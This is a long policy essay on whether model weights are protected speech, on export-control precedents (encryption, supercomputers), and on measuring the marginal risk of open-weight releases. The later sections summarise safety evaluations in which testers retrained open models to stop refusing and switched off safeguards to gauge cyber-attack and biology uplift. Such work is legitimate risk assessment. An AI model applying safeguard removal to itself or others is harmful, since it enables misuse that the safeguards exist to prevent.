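Comparing model weights to object code doesn't settle whether weights are protected speech either. The Ninth Circuit panel said it had no evidence about how people used object code and expressed no opinion on it. Mark and Scher nonetheless rely on the comparison, saying that the court declined to protect object code. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit treated object code as speech when one programmer shared it with another.

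### Weights as a record of other people's speech

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, comes to the opposite conclusion in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He separates a language model's algorithms from its weights. He treats the algorithms as instructions, which courts often let governments restrict under intermediate scrutiny. The weights, he argues, are data that represent a huge collection of human writing, which is "pure speech". He adds that developers choose what goes into the collection and how much each part counts, as an editor does. He therefore thinks laws aimed at creating or distributing language models should face strict scrutiny.

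He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws limiting how social media companies moderate posts. The Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is itself expressive, even when a company uses algorithms to curate it.

Paradis responds to the point about unreadable numbers that nobody can read the pits on a compact disc, but the First Amendment still covers the music. He also argues that a model does contain a point of view. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC, and the Chinese government audits training data because the choice of text affects what a model expresses.

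Speech stored on a compact disc is still protected, even though only a machine can decode it. But a disc player reproduces the song that the musicians recorded, whereas a model produces answers that its developer has never seen and may disagree with. Paradis accepts that models abstract their sources much more than a recording does, but says there is no reason in existing doctrine why this should matter. One reason it matters is that the First Amendment covers the disc because of the song stored on it, and a model does not store a particular work in that way.

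The comparison with an editor is stronger for some models than others. Someone who trains a model on the writings of one political movement, to present its ideas, is making an editorial choice that the public can recognise. A company that trains on most of the public internet also makes choices, but it often keeps them secret and makes many of them to improve performance. A judge might treat the first model as protected speech but not the second.

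Even if weights are pure speech, courts would not automatically apply strict scrutiny to limits on them. Paradis compares limits on a model's size to limits on an image's resolution or a piece of music's tone. But in 1989 the Supreme Court used a more lenient test when New York City controlled the volume at Central Park concerts, because the city was concerned about noise and not about the music's message. A limit on model size might be neutral in the same way, but a rule against models that favour one political party would not be. Even Lawfare says that courts would rightly strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

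### The rights of people who use models

A developer may do better by relying on the rights of the people who want the model. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the First Amendment rights of the Americans who wanted to read the material, so the foreign publishers did not need any of their own. Mark and Scher think readers' rights are perhaps the best argument for protecting what language models write. Defense Distributed makes a similar argument in its petition, saying that members of its fellow plaintiff, the Second Amendment Foundation, want to receive the gun files.

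The argument works only if the recipient is receiving speech. A Lawfare article argues that a model's answers are not anyone's expression. ChatGPT can describe how the western corn rootworm mates, which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about, or name a favourite Beatle whom neither the user nor the company would choose. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects people who use a model to express themselves, even if its wording surprises them. Someone who has a model draft a letter to a senator and then sends it is plainly speaking. It is less clear that someone who asks a model how to fix a failed chemical reaction is speaking or hearing another person speak. That use is more like consulting a reference book.

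The case that Krause cited on aeronautical charts was about a reference book, a guide to mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit treated the book as pure thought and expression and the chart as a product. By that reasoning, weights resemble the chart because people use them to get a result without reading them, but the text a model produces resembles the mushroom guide. A ban on the weights file also stops users from generating that text with it.

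People can also claim a right to tools for expression. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers, although paper and ink are not themselves speech. A Lawfare article accepts that models are partly tools of this kind but says that the First Amendment protects them less than speech itself. Rozenshtein makes a similar concession, comparing models to video games. He says the government could not ban the sale of a game just because the file is object code, but adds that most people use models over the internet and don't need the weights.

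Whether that last point is enough depends on what the user wants to do. Someone who wants help with a letter loses little by using a hosted service. A novelist whose violent scenes the service refuses to write, or a reporter who can't send confidential documents to an outside company, may need a model on their own computer. A court applying intermediate scrutiny would ask whether people like these had other adequate ways to communicate. It would probably be more sympathetic to them if the government wanted to stop every open release rather than a few dangerous ones.

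### Assuming protection without conceding it

Mark and Scher support restrictions on dangerous models and want those restrictions to survive a legal challenge. They think courts will probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights. The case for protection is clearest for research papers. If the government classified AI research and stopped people from publishing it, it would impose a prior restraint, as it tried to do with the Pentagon Papers, and would need hard evidence of grave and immediate harm.

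The table shows how much protection each author gives the different parts of an AI system. Paradis gives weights more protection than algorithms, and the others do roughly the reverse.

| | Source code or algorithms | Weights | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozenshtein | Protected when people use them to express ideas | Not generally protected | Users may have a right to use models |
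| Lawfare | Some are expression | Almost never expression | Generally not human expression, though users have some rights |
| Paradis | Usually intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny for language models | Left open |
| Mark and Scher | Probably protected | Probably not protected | Probably protected when people use the model to express themselves |

Mark and Scher doubt that weights are speech, but they advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection. They would give a licensing scheme clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and require the government to justify any refusal. This is sensible, because these procedures would protect the scheme if a judge ruled that weights are speech. If weights turned out not to be speech, developers would still get quicker and more predictable decisions than Bernstein did.

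The safeguards would not resolve every objection. Officials usually test a language model by asking it questions and reading the answers. If the government refuses a licence because a model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon, it has refused because of what the text says. Mark and Scher see a real chance that a court would call this a content-based rule and apply strict scrutiny. Lawfare considers the same kind of test a regulation of dangerous abilities and compares it to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison would fit an agent that breaks into a computer better than a model that writes instructions, because the danger of instructions comes from somebody understanding them.

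Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* to show that a rule could pass strict scrutiny. In that 2010 case, the Supreme Court let the government ban Americans from training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes, without proving that an attack was imminent. The case supports restrictions based on future harm. But the law covered only help that people gave in coordination with a designated group or under its direction, and the Court stressed that they remained free to speak independently. A developer who posts weights for everyone is not working with any such group, so *Holder* would be a better precedent for restricting a developer who trained a model for one.

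Lower courts have often upheld software controls without relying on *Holder*. Mark and Scher mention an engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions. He argued that code is speech, but in 2008 a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss the indictment. Such cases suggest that a court could avoid deciding whether weights are speech. As in *Corley*, it could assume that the file is partly speech and uphold the restriction because of what the file does.

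### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Witnesses could tell a court how researchers use weights, whether researchers share them to communicate results, and how far a developer's choice of training text shapes the views expressed in a model's output. They could also explain what users lose if a model is available only through a company's website. Statements from cryptographers about how they used source code helped Bernstein. Defense Distributed lost partly because its complaint offered so little evidence of this kind. A developer who wants to argue that its model is an edited collection would probably have to disclose how it chose the training text.

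Judges will have to decide whether the First Amendment covers a message that only a machine can decode, whether a model's answer can be speech if no person holds the opinion in it, and whether a test for dangerous answers is a rule about content. These are questions of doctrine that testimony cannot settle, and two judges who accepted the same facts about weights could still answer them differently.

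Defense Distributed's petition also raises a question of doctrine, but an answer would be of limited help to model developers. The Sixth Circuit protected source code in *Junger* because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Even if the Supreme Court took the case and adopted that rule, a developer would still have to persuade a court that people use weights in the same way.

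## Foreign availability

Bernstein and Junger argued that the government had no right to control their programs. Software companies argued that the controls didn't work, because a customer in Munich who could not buy strong encryption from an American firm would buy it from a German one. Export law calls this foreign availability, meaning that people abroad can get a controlled item from other sources, in comparable quality and in enough quantity to defeat the control.

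An item can be available abroad without being published. A Swiss company might keep its designs secret and still sell its machine tools to a country that the United States wants to keep from getting them. The legal effect also differs, because published material falls outside the EAR automatically, while foreign availability doesn't change an item's controls until officials find that it exists.

### The four tests

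The classic version of the rule is section 5(f) of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which appears with its later amendments in the US Code's *National security controls* (2015). It told the Commerce Department to keep checking whether rival countries could get controlled goods elsewhere. If they could, the department generally had to stop requiring a licence. Part 768 of the EAR, BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, divides the question into four tests, and an item has to pass all of them:

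1. The item is available in fact. The country makes it or can get it from a third country. Under the 1979 Act, the third country's own export controls did not rule this out if they were ineffective.
2. It comes from a foreign source, meaning someone outside American jurisdiction. BIS also asks how far the foreign item depends on American technology.
3. Its quality is comparable. It has the characteristics that put the American item on the control list, and it is similar in function, technological approach, performance, service life and "any other attribute relevant to the purpose" of the control.
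4. The quantity is sufficient to make the American control ineffective. For a rival such as China or Russia, this means enough to meet its military needs. Ten good machine tools a year would not defeat a control if the rival's aircraft industry needed a thousand.

The 1979 Act favoured exporters. Commerce had to accept an exporter's written claim of foreign availability if reasonable evidence supported it, unless reliable evidence, such as a laboratory test or an intelligence report, contradicted it. Catalogues, photographs and trade-press articles could count as evidence. If the department did not publish its answer within about five months, it could no longer require a licence for the item.

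The president could keep a control for national security reasons despite foreign availability, but had to negotiate with the supplier countries to cut off the supply. If the talks did not succeed within six months, or eighteen with an extension, the licence requirement had to end. This made sense for goods made by a few foreign companies, whose governments could stop the sales.

BIS has rarely used the procedure in recent years. Its *Office of Technology Evaluation* page lists a single assessment, which began in July 2014 when the trade association SEMI complained about controls on plasma etching machines, which chip factories use to cut fine patterns. SEMI said that Chinese firms now made comparable machines. BIS officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a chip factory that used a Chinese machine. In February 2015, according to the Federal Register, the under secretary in charge of BIS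 found that the machines were available to China in sufficient quantity and comparable quality.

Even then, American manufacturers could not export the machines without restriction. BIS asked the State Department to propose removing them from the Wassenaar list. That May, BIS made them eligible for a licence exception for civilian customers (Federal Register, 2015). This case was easy to assess because officials could inspect a Chinese machine and compare its performance with an entry on the control list.

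### What the 2018 Act kept

Congress repealed most of the 1979 Act in 2018 but left existing regulations in force. The version of Part 768 current in June 2026 still cites the Act as its authority and counts Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members since 2004, as "controlled countries".

The 2018 Act kept the idea of foreign availability but dropped the exporter's right to a particular outcome. Under section 4813(a)(6), in the US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, Commerce must have a process for assessing whether a foreign item is good enough and plentiful enough to make a control ineffective. The process must include "a mechanism to address that disparity", which could mean lifting the control or negotiating with the supplier's government, but the Act does not require Commerce to lift the control. The US Code's *Statement of policy* for the Act adds only that unilateral controls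 on items widely available abroad are generally less effective, and that the government should use them only to protect specific national interests.

Section 4817 deals with "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The president must set up a process, involving several agencies, to identify them. Under section 4817(a)(2)(B), the process has to take three factors into account:

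- how the technology is developing in foreign countries
- how export controls might affect its development in the United States
- how effective the controls would be at limiting its spread abroad

The process must also give the public notice and a chance to comment.

The four tests concern an item that somebody abroad already supplies. Under the section 4817 factors, officials can also consider future supply, such as a foreign laboratory that will probably catch up next year. They might decide that this makes a control pointless, or that a year's delay is worth having. The Act does not assign weights to the factors. It also exempts export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so a company that thinks officials ignored the factors can do little about it.

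### Forty bits, then fifty-six

The best-known dispute about foreign availability took place outside the official procedure. When President Clinton transferred control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, he determined that these exports could harm the country "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. The U.S. District Court's *Opinion* (1997) in Bernstein's case quotes this finding. Clinton added in his order that the government could not debate the availability of foreign products in public or in court without revealing classified information. BIS still exempts the transferred encryption items from mandatory review of foreign availability.

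The United States limited encryption exports by key length. An encryption key is a secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. From 1992, American companies could easily export mass-market software that used 40-bit keys with either of two approved ciphers. Stronger products for general sale rarely got a licence.

In 1996 a National Research Council committee recommended making it easy to export products with the 56-bit cipher DES, which it thought was strong enough for most commercial customers. The committee wanted the government to relax export controls gradually but not abolish them. It observed that the controls had also reduced the supply of strong encryption in the United States, because companies disliked making separate versions for export. That December, the Commerce Department agreed to let companies export 56-bit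 products after a one-time review, but only if they promised to develop key recovery, which would give investigators a way to obtain a user's key.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 and used it to find a DES key in 56 hours. The machine tried about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows roughly how long it would take to try every possible key.

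| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | 120 billion billion years |

Two months later the administration announced it would drop the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, and the new rule took effect at the end of the year. By then foreign customers knew how much it cost to break the strongest encryption most American companies could sell them.

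The limit was meant to leave foreigners with encryption that the National Security Agency could break but ordinary criminals could not. No fixed limit could do that for long, because computing kept getting cheaper. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours on about 250 university workstations. A limit low enough for the agency soon became too low to protect a bank, and raising it enough to protect the bank would soon have left the agency unable to break the encryption.

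### Available but little used

In June 1999 Lance Hoffman of George Washington University and colleagues published a survey of foreign encryption products. They counted 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used strong ciphers such as Triple DES, and Hoffman's team judged that foreign products were on average about as good as American ones. One author worked for Network Associates, which owned PGP and wanted to export it, but the products existed and anyone could check the list.

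Officials replied that many foreign encryption products were less secure than their makers claimed, and that few people used them. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, concluded that the controls probably had a negligible effect on American companies' share of the general-purpose software market, because many buyers didn't know what encryption the software contained.

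Web browsers support the second reply. The export version of Netscape, one of the leading browsers, used 40-bit encryption with most websites, while the American version used 128-bit encryption. An Australian program called Fortify could upgrade the export version for free, but only people who had heard of it would install it, and most used the encryption that came with the browser. A survey of products cannot show this difference in use, because it counts an obscure program and a popular one equally.

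The 805 products are good evidence that a foreign army or bank could get strong encryption, but weak evidence about everyone else. An agency that wants to read as many messages as possible benefits if millions of people keep weak default encryption for several more years. The National Research Council's committee accepted that relaxing the controls would make intelligence work harder. But officials never published an estimate of how much the controls helped, so outsiders could not compare the benefit with the lost sales or the damage to security.

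Some of that damage lasted long after the limits ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak keys that programmers had added in the 1990s to comply with the export rules.

The encryption case shows that a numerical limit can affect ordinary users while doing little to stop determined ones. Key length was a good measure of the time an attacker needed to try every key, and for years the limits probably kept ordinary foreign users on weaker software. That was useful for general surveillance, but it would be nearly useless if the government's main fear were a small group willing to search for a better product.

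### Public source code since 2000

In January 2000 the Commerce Department stopped using key length to decide whether companies could sell most encryption products abroad, though many still needed a technical review. It also allowed anyone to publish encryption source code on the internet without a licence or a review if they sent the department a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. The code had to be publicly available and free of licence fees or royalties, and the code on Karn's disk qualified.

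The duty to notify has since almost disappeared. In March 2021 BIS dropped it for public source code that uses standard cryptography. It still applies to "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means proprietary or unpublished methods, so a programmer who posts a previously unpublished home-made cipher still has to email BIS and the NSA. Public source code that meets these conditions is outside the EAR, and so is any published object code compiled from it.

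The Commerce list's main entry for encryption products still covers common ciphers with keys longer than 56 bits, which now includes almost everything in ordinary use. BIS can keep this obsolete threshold because exceptions free most of these products from individual licences, but companies still have to find out which exception they qualify for.

### The lower bound of controllability

Supercomputers, the most powerful computers of their day, are a clearer test of a numerical threshold, because researchers tried to work out what the number should be. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly. They later defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The threshold was 195 MTOPS in 1991 and 1,500 by early 1994. By then, makers of desktop workstations were complaining that the government treated them as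 supercomputer companies.

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, proposed a method for setting the threshold for computer export controls. It argued that the controls made sense only if some important military problems required powerful computers, hostile countries were capable of working on those problems, and governments could control the machines.

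They used the third condition to set a lower bound on the threshold, the speed below which control was hopeless. They estimated it from factors such as how many machines companies had sold, how small the machines were, how many dealers handled them and how easily owners could upgrade them. They allowed up to two years after a product's launch for its market to mature. The upper bound was the speed needed for the least demanding serious military work that machines below the lower bound could not do, because a higher threshold would have removed controls from the computers that this work required.

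In mid-1995 they found one group of military research and development tasks starting at about 7,000 MTOPS. They found another group, of military operations such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, starting at about 10,000. The next table compares these figures with their estimate and forecasts for the lower bound.

| Date | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Workable thresholds |
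|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | From about 5,000 to 7,000, protecting both groups |
| Late 1996 or 1997 (forecast) | About 7,500 | From about 7,500 to 10,000, protecting only military operations |
| Before 2000 (forecast) | More than 16,000 | None that would protect the whole of either group |

On these forecasts, the government would lose the ability to protect the start of the first group in perhaps two years, and the start of the second in less than five. More demanding work would remain above the lower bound, so a higher threshold might still have some use. But Goodman and colleagues suspected that by the end of the decade, computers whose export nobody could control would handle most military applications. They recommended reviewing both bounds at least once a year. The 1979 Act had already allowed the Commerce Department to raise performance thresholds annually, but officials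 tended to wait for intense industry pressure.

### What the auditors disputed

In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the thresholds for computer export licences and made them depend on the buyer's country. For Russia, China and similar countries, a company needed a licence to sell computers of 2,000 MTOPS or more to a military customer, but could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilians without one. The number of licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

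In this dispute the executive branch wanted looser controls, and the objections came from Congress and its auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO). GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) said that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable, had not calculated what better enforcement would cost, and used some vague criteria. For example, the study put the number of units sold at which tracking became difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. Officials also could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military customers when, according to the study, control was already hopeless below 4,000.

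GAO then looked at foreign suppliers. American companies' subsidiaries dominated the overseas market and had to obey American controls. Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls, and the computers built in Russia, China and India were believed to have limited capabilities. GAO concluded that countries such as China could not readily obtain computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

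The two findings can both be true, because GAO applied the foreign availability criteria of the 1979 Act, which require a foreign source, and Goodman and colleagues did not. An American computer that a dealer in a third country resells to a weapons laboratory has escaped control, even if no foreign company makes anything like it. Better enforcement might help prevent such resales, but it would do nothing about a foreign manufacturer.

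GAO was right that the Stanford forecasts lacked data on actual leakage. The agencies it asked had no evidence that anyone had illegally upgraded an exported machine past the limits. But exporters did commit simpler violations. After the 1996 change, they illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million.

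An Energy Department study described by GAO concluded in June 1998 that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if all countries stopped testing. India and Pakistan could probably make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS than before, because they had collected data from their nuclear tests that May. A country starting from nothing would need only personal computers for its first simple designs. This was a different problem with the thresholds, because the danger from a machine depended heavily on what else its owner had, and much of the useful work could be done on machines below any threshold that officials could enforce.

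The case for control was getting weaker. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, still found the controls viable, "although much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for fast computers, but few that were all of extremely important, within a rival's reach and impossible to do well on computers whose export could not be controlled. After the thresholds rose again in July 1999, GAO complained in *Export Controls: National Security Risks and Revisions to Controls on Computers* that the law defined neither "widely available" nor "uncontrollable".

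By December 2000, GAO called the system ineffective because a country could match the power of a controlled computer by linking many uncontrolled ones. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts such a cluster of ordinary workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. December 2000 is probably the best date for the end of a workable threshold on single machines, and it is close to the Stanford forecast. The government still kept a threshold, which by 2002 was 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the 1996 limit for military customers in China. In 2006, BIS replaced MTOPS with a new measure of speed.

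Delay still had some value. Goodman and colleagues wrote in 1995 that the country benefits when rivals have to spend more money, time and effort to get the same technology. They also thought computing controls had worked during the Cold War, when suppliers were few and machines were large and rare. The later failure is better evidence about thresholds on mass-produced components that buyers can combine than about equipment that a handful of companies make and that buyers cannot assemble from smaller pieces.

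A threshold on the computing used to train an AI model, such as the 10^26 operations in BIS's rule on model weights, has some of the same weaknesses as the supercomputer thresholds. Better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, much as clustering produced a supercomputer from ordinary machines. Training computation also measures a model's abilities less directly than key length measures the strength of encryption, because two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they help people do. But the supercomputer thresholds covered machines that companies were already selling by the thousand. A threshold for the most expensive training runs covers far fewer developers, so officials could identify them more easily.

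### Applying the test to a foreign model

Suppose the United States stops an American developer from publishing a model's weights, and the developer replies that a foreign company has already posted a similar model. Three of the four tests look easy to apply. Anyone with an internet connection can download the foreign weights, the company is outside American jurisdiction, and one copy is enough because users can duplicate it at almost no cost. But the foreign-source test would be harder to apply if the company had made its model by fine-tuning American open weights.

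Nearly all the argument would be about comparable quality, which under Part 768 depends on the purpose of the control. If officials restricted the American model because it could help a beginner make a biological weapon, the developer would have to show that the foreign model gave similar help with that task, not just that it was as good at writing software. If the developer succeeded, it could also argue for the release of weaker models, because BIS extends a finding of foreign availability to similar items that perform no better.

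The quantity test fits this danger badly because BIS defines it by a country's military needs, which a terrorist group does not have. The behavior of browser users in the 1990s suggests a better test: whether the people the government worries about would find the foreign model and choose it. Many casual users might not bother, but a group planning an attack has a strong reason to look, so low use of a foreign model is weak evidence that such a group would not use it.

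Officials can correct a mistaken finding about etching machines, at least for future sales. If the Chinese manufacturer closed or its machines turned out to be poor, BIS could restore the licence requirement and American companies would have to stop shipping. If officials allowed the release of model weights because they wrongly found that foreign models were of comparable quality, they could not undo the mistake, because nobody can recall published weights. This is a reason to demand better evidence for weights than the catalogues and photographs that exporters could rely on under the 1979 Act.

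## Measuring what an open-weight release adds

The foreign-availability test is whether a buyer could get an equally good machine elsewhere. Researchers who assess open-weight models make a similar comparison when they estimate marginal uplift, which is how much a new model adds to someone's ability to cause harm. For a particular group attempting a particular harm, marginal uplift is the chance of success if the weights are public minus the chance of success with the best alternative.

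How much an open-weight release adds depends on who uses it. A state weapons laboratory will probably succeed without the model, and someone who can't follow instructions will fail even with it, so the release adds almost nothing for either. It adds most for people who could nearly succeed alone and lack only what the model supplies.

### Five baselines for one model

Suppose a small group with little training would have a 6% chance of carrying out a harmful project with a newly released model. The table shows how much of that chance the release adds, depending on what the group would otherwise use. All the numbers are invented.

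| What the group would otherwise use | Chance of success without the release | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1% | 5 points |
| A closed model whose safeguards stop them | 2% | 4 points |
| The best earlier open model | 5% | 1 point |
| A closed model whose safeguards they can get around | 7% | None |
| The earlier open model now, and an equally good foreign one in six months | 5% now, 6% later | 1 point for six months, then none |

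The baseline is defined as the best alternative this group really has, so an assessor can't simply pick a row. If the group can get around a closed model's safeguards, the release adds nothing; otherwise it adds one point, perhaps for only six months. The web-search row is still useful because it shows how much AI models have added altogether, but it would be a mistake to attribute all five points to the latest release.

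### Where the idea came from

In early 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues objected in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that studies of the dangers rarely compared open models with anything. A study might show that a model gave accurate information about dangerous pathogens but not check whether the same information was on Wikipedia.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for assessing the risk that an open-weight release adds. An assessor identifies the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the remaining uncertainties. The paper checks seven earlier studies against these steps and finds six of them incomplete.

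Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two harms. They judged the added risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an open image model fine-tuned for the purpose let people without any skill produce them on a phone.

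They also said that the method does not weigh a release's benefits against its risks and covers only dangers that someone has already thought of.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, published the report in July 2024, using marginal risk as its standard. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act. It also cautioned that releasing an unsafe system is not wise just because equally unsafe ones already exist.

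### How developers use the comparison

OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is weak protection if users can retrain it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. They trained it to stop refusing, and then to do as well as possible at biology and at breaking into computers. They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

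The team compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and with open models from three Chinese developers. It did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. It generally did better than the open models, but often only slightly. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

Two of the researchers' choices bias this estimate in opposite directions. They did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably understated what an attacker could already do and overstated what gpt-oss added. But they used a version of o3 without its safeguards, because an attacker might get around them. For attackers who could not, the comparison understates how much gpt-oss added over o3.

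OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company considered in deciding to release the models. The first was whether a retrained gpt-oss could reach OpenAI's "High" level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do. OpenAI answered no to both. The second answer can change whenever a competitor releases a better open model, while the "High" level stays fixed.

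Newer developers have relied mainly on comparison with other open models. When Thinking Machines, an American company, released its Inkling models in 2026, it asked whether they would add material risk beyond existing open models. It had four outside organisations test the models, retrained them to comply with harmful requests, and concluded that they would not add such risk. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* adds that matching existing models on dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient", because a model that matches them can still make those capabilities easier to use.

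Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates the company's first open model as "Limited" for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for loss of control. The rating means that, relative to comparable open models, the model does not materially expand the threats or shift the balance between attackers and defenders. The same model could therefore have received a worse rating a year earlier, when comparable open models were weaker.

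*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends scaling scrutiny to how an open model compares with closed ones, with the most testing for a model that surpasses them all. It also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with these baselines.

### How many months behind

If open models are far behind closed ones, a strong new open release could add a lot for people who can't misuse the closed ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

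The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. The best open model at the time, the Chinese GLM-5.2, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On one of these, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its setup for them.

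Other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months for cyber tasks. An AISI report on broader trends gives four to eight months for general performance.

The choice of tests can greatly change how far an open model appears to lag behind the best models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluated the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model looked about two months behind the best American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. CAISI put the gap at about eight months, using tests it had committed to in advance, some of which were not public.

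Measuring the gap in months also doesn't show how much better the leading models are. CAISI scores models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times higher. When closed models improve suddenly, as they did in April 2026, the gap in ability grows immediately, even if the gap in months has not had time to change.

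In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer, Moonshot AI, was about to release the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) supports opposite conclusions about what the release adds, depending on the baseline. Compared with the strongest American models, Kimi K3 adds nothing. On a 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, while those models reached step 28.5. In a test of writing attacks on known browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

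But the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the test. For an attacker who cannot do that, the relevant comparison is with GLM-5.2, which reached only step 11 on average. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results are poor evidence about attacks on well-run companies, but they do show a real gain over GLM-5.2 against small, badly protected ones.

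### Trials with novices

These tests measure what a model can do by itself, but uplift depends on what people can do with it. The most direct evidence therefore comes from trials that compare people given a model with people who have only the internet. Most of these trials concern biology.

Early studies found little uplift. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), OpenAI tested 100 people with and without GPT-4 in 2024 and found at most a mild benefit that could have been due to chance, and the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. Results for later models are more mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that a laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight people found no evidence of uplift, while another trial found that performance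 improved by a factor of 2.53 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 with Claude Sonnet 4.

Two more trials appeared in February 2026, and they seem to disagree. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to work on at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and the true figure is probably between 2.63 and 6.87. They also beat biologists on three of the four tests that both groups took. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices could have used them more effectively.

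In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks on harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus. Of the participants with access to language models, 5.2% finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Participants with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

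The obvious explanation is that models help with knowledge and reasoning but not with handling cells and pipettes. In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, checked this against the laboratory notebooks. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), looked at one task that began with choosing the right materials from a list. In the original trial, 56 people in the model group were counted as choosing correctly. But many had asked for the right materials along with others, and only 29 went on to use the right materials with the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

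Bad advice from the models held people back, as did poor manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, which is a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models. But their finding doesn't show that current models would produce a large uplift, because people who got better advice might still have failed in the lab.

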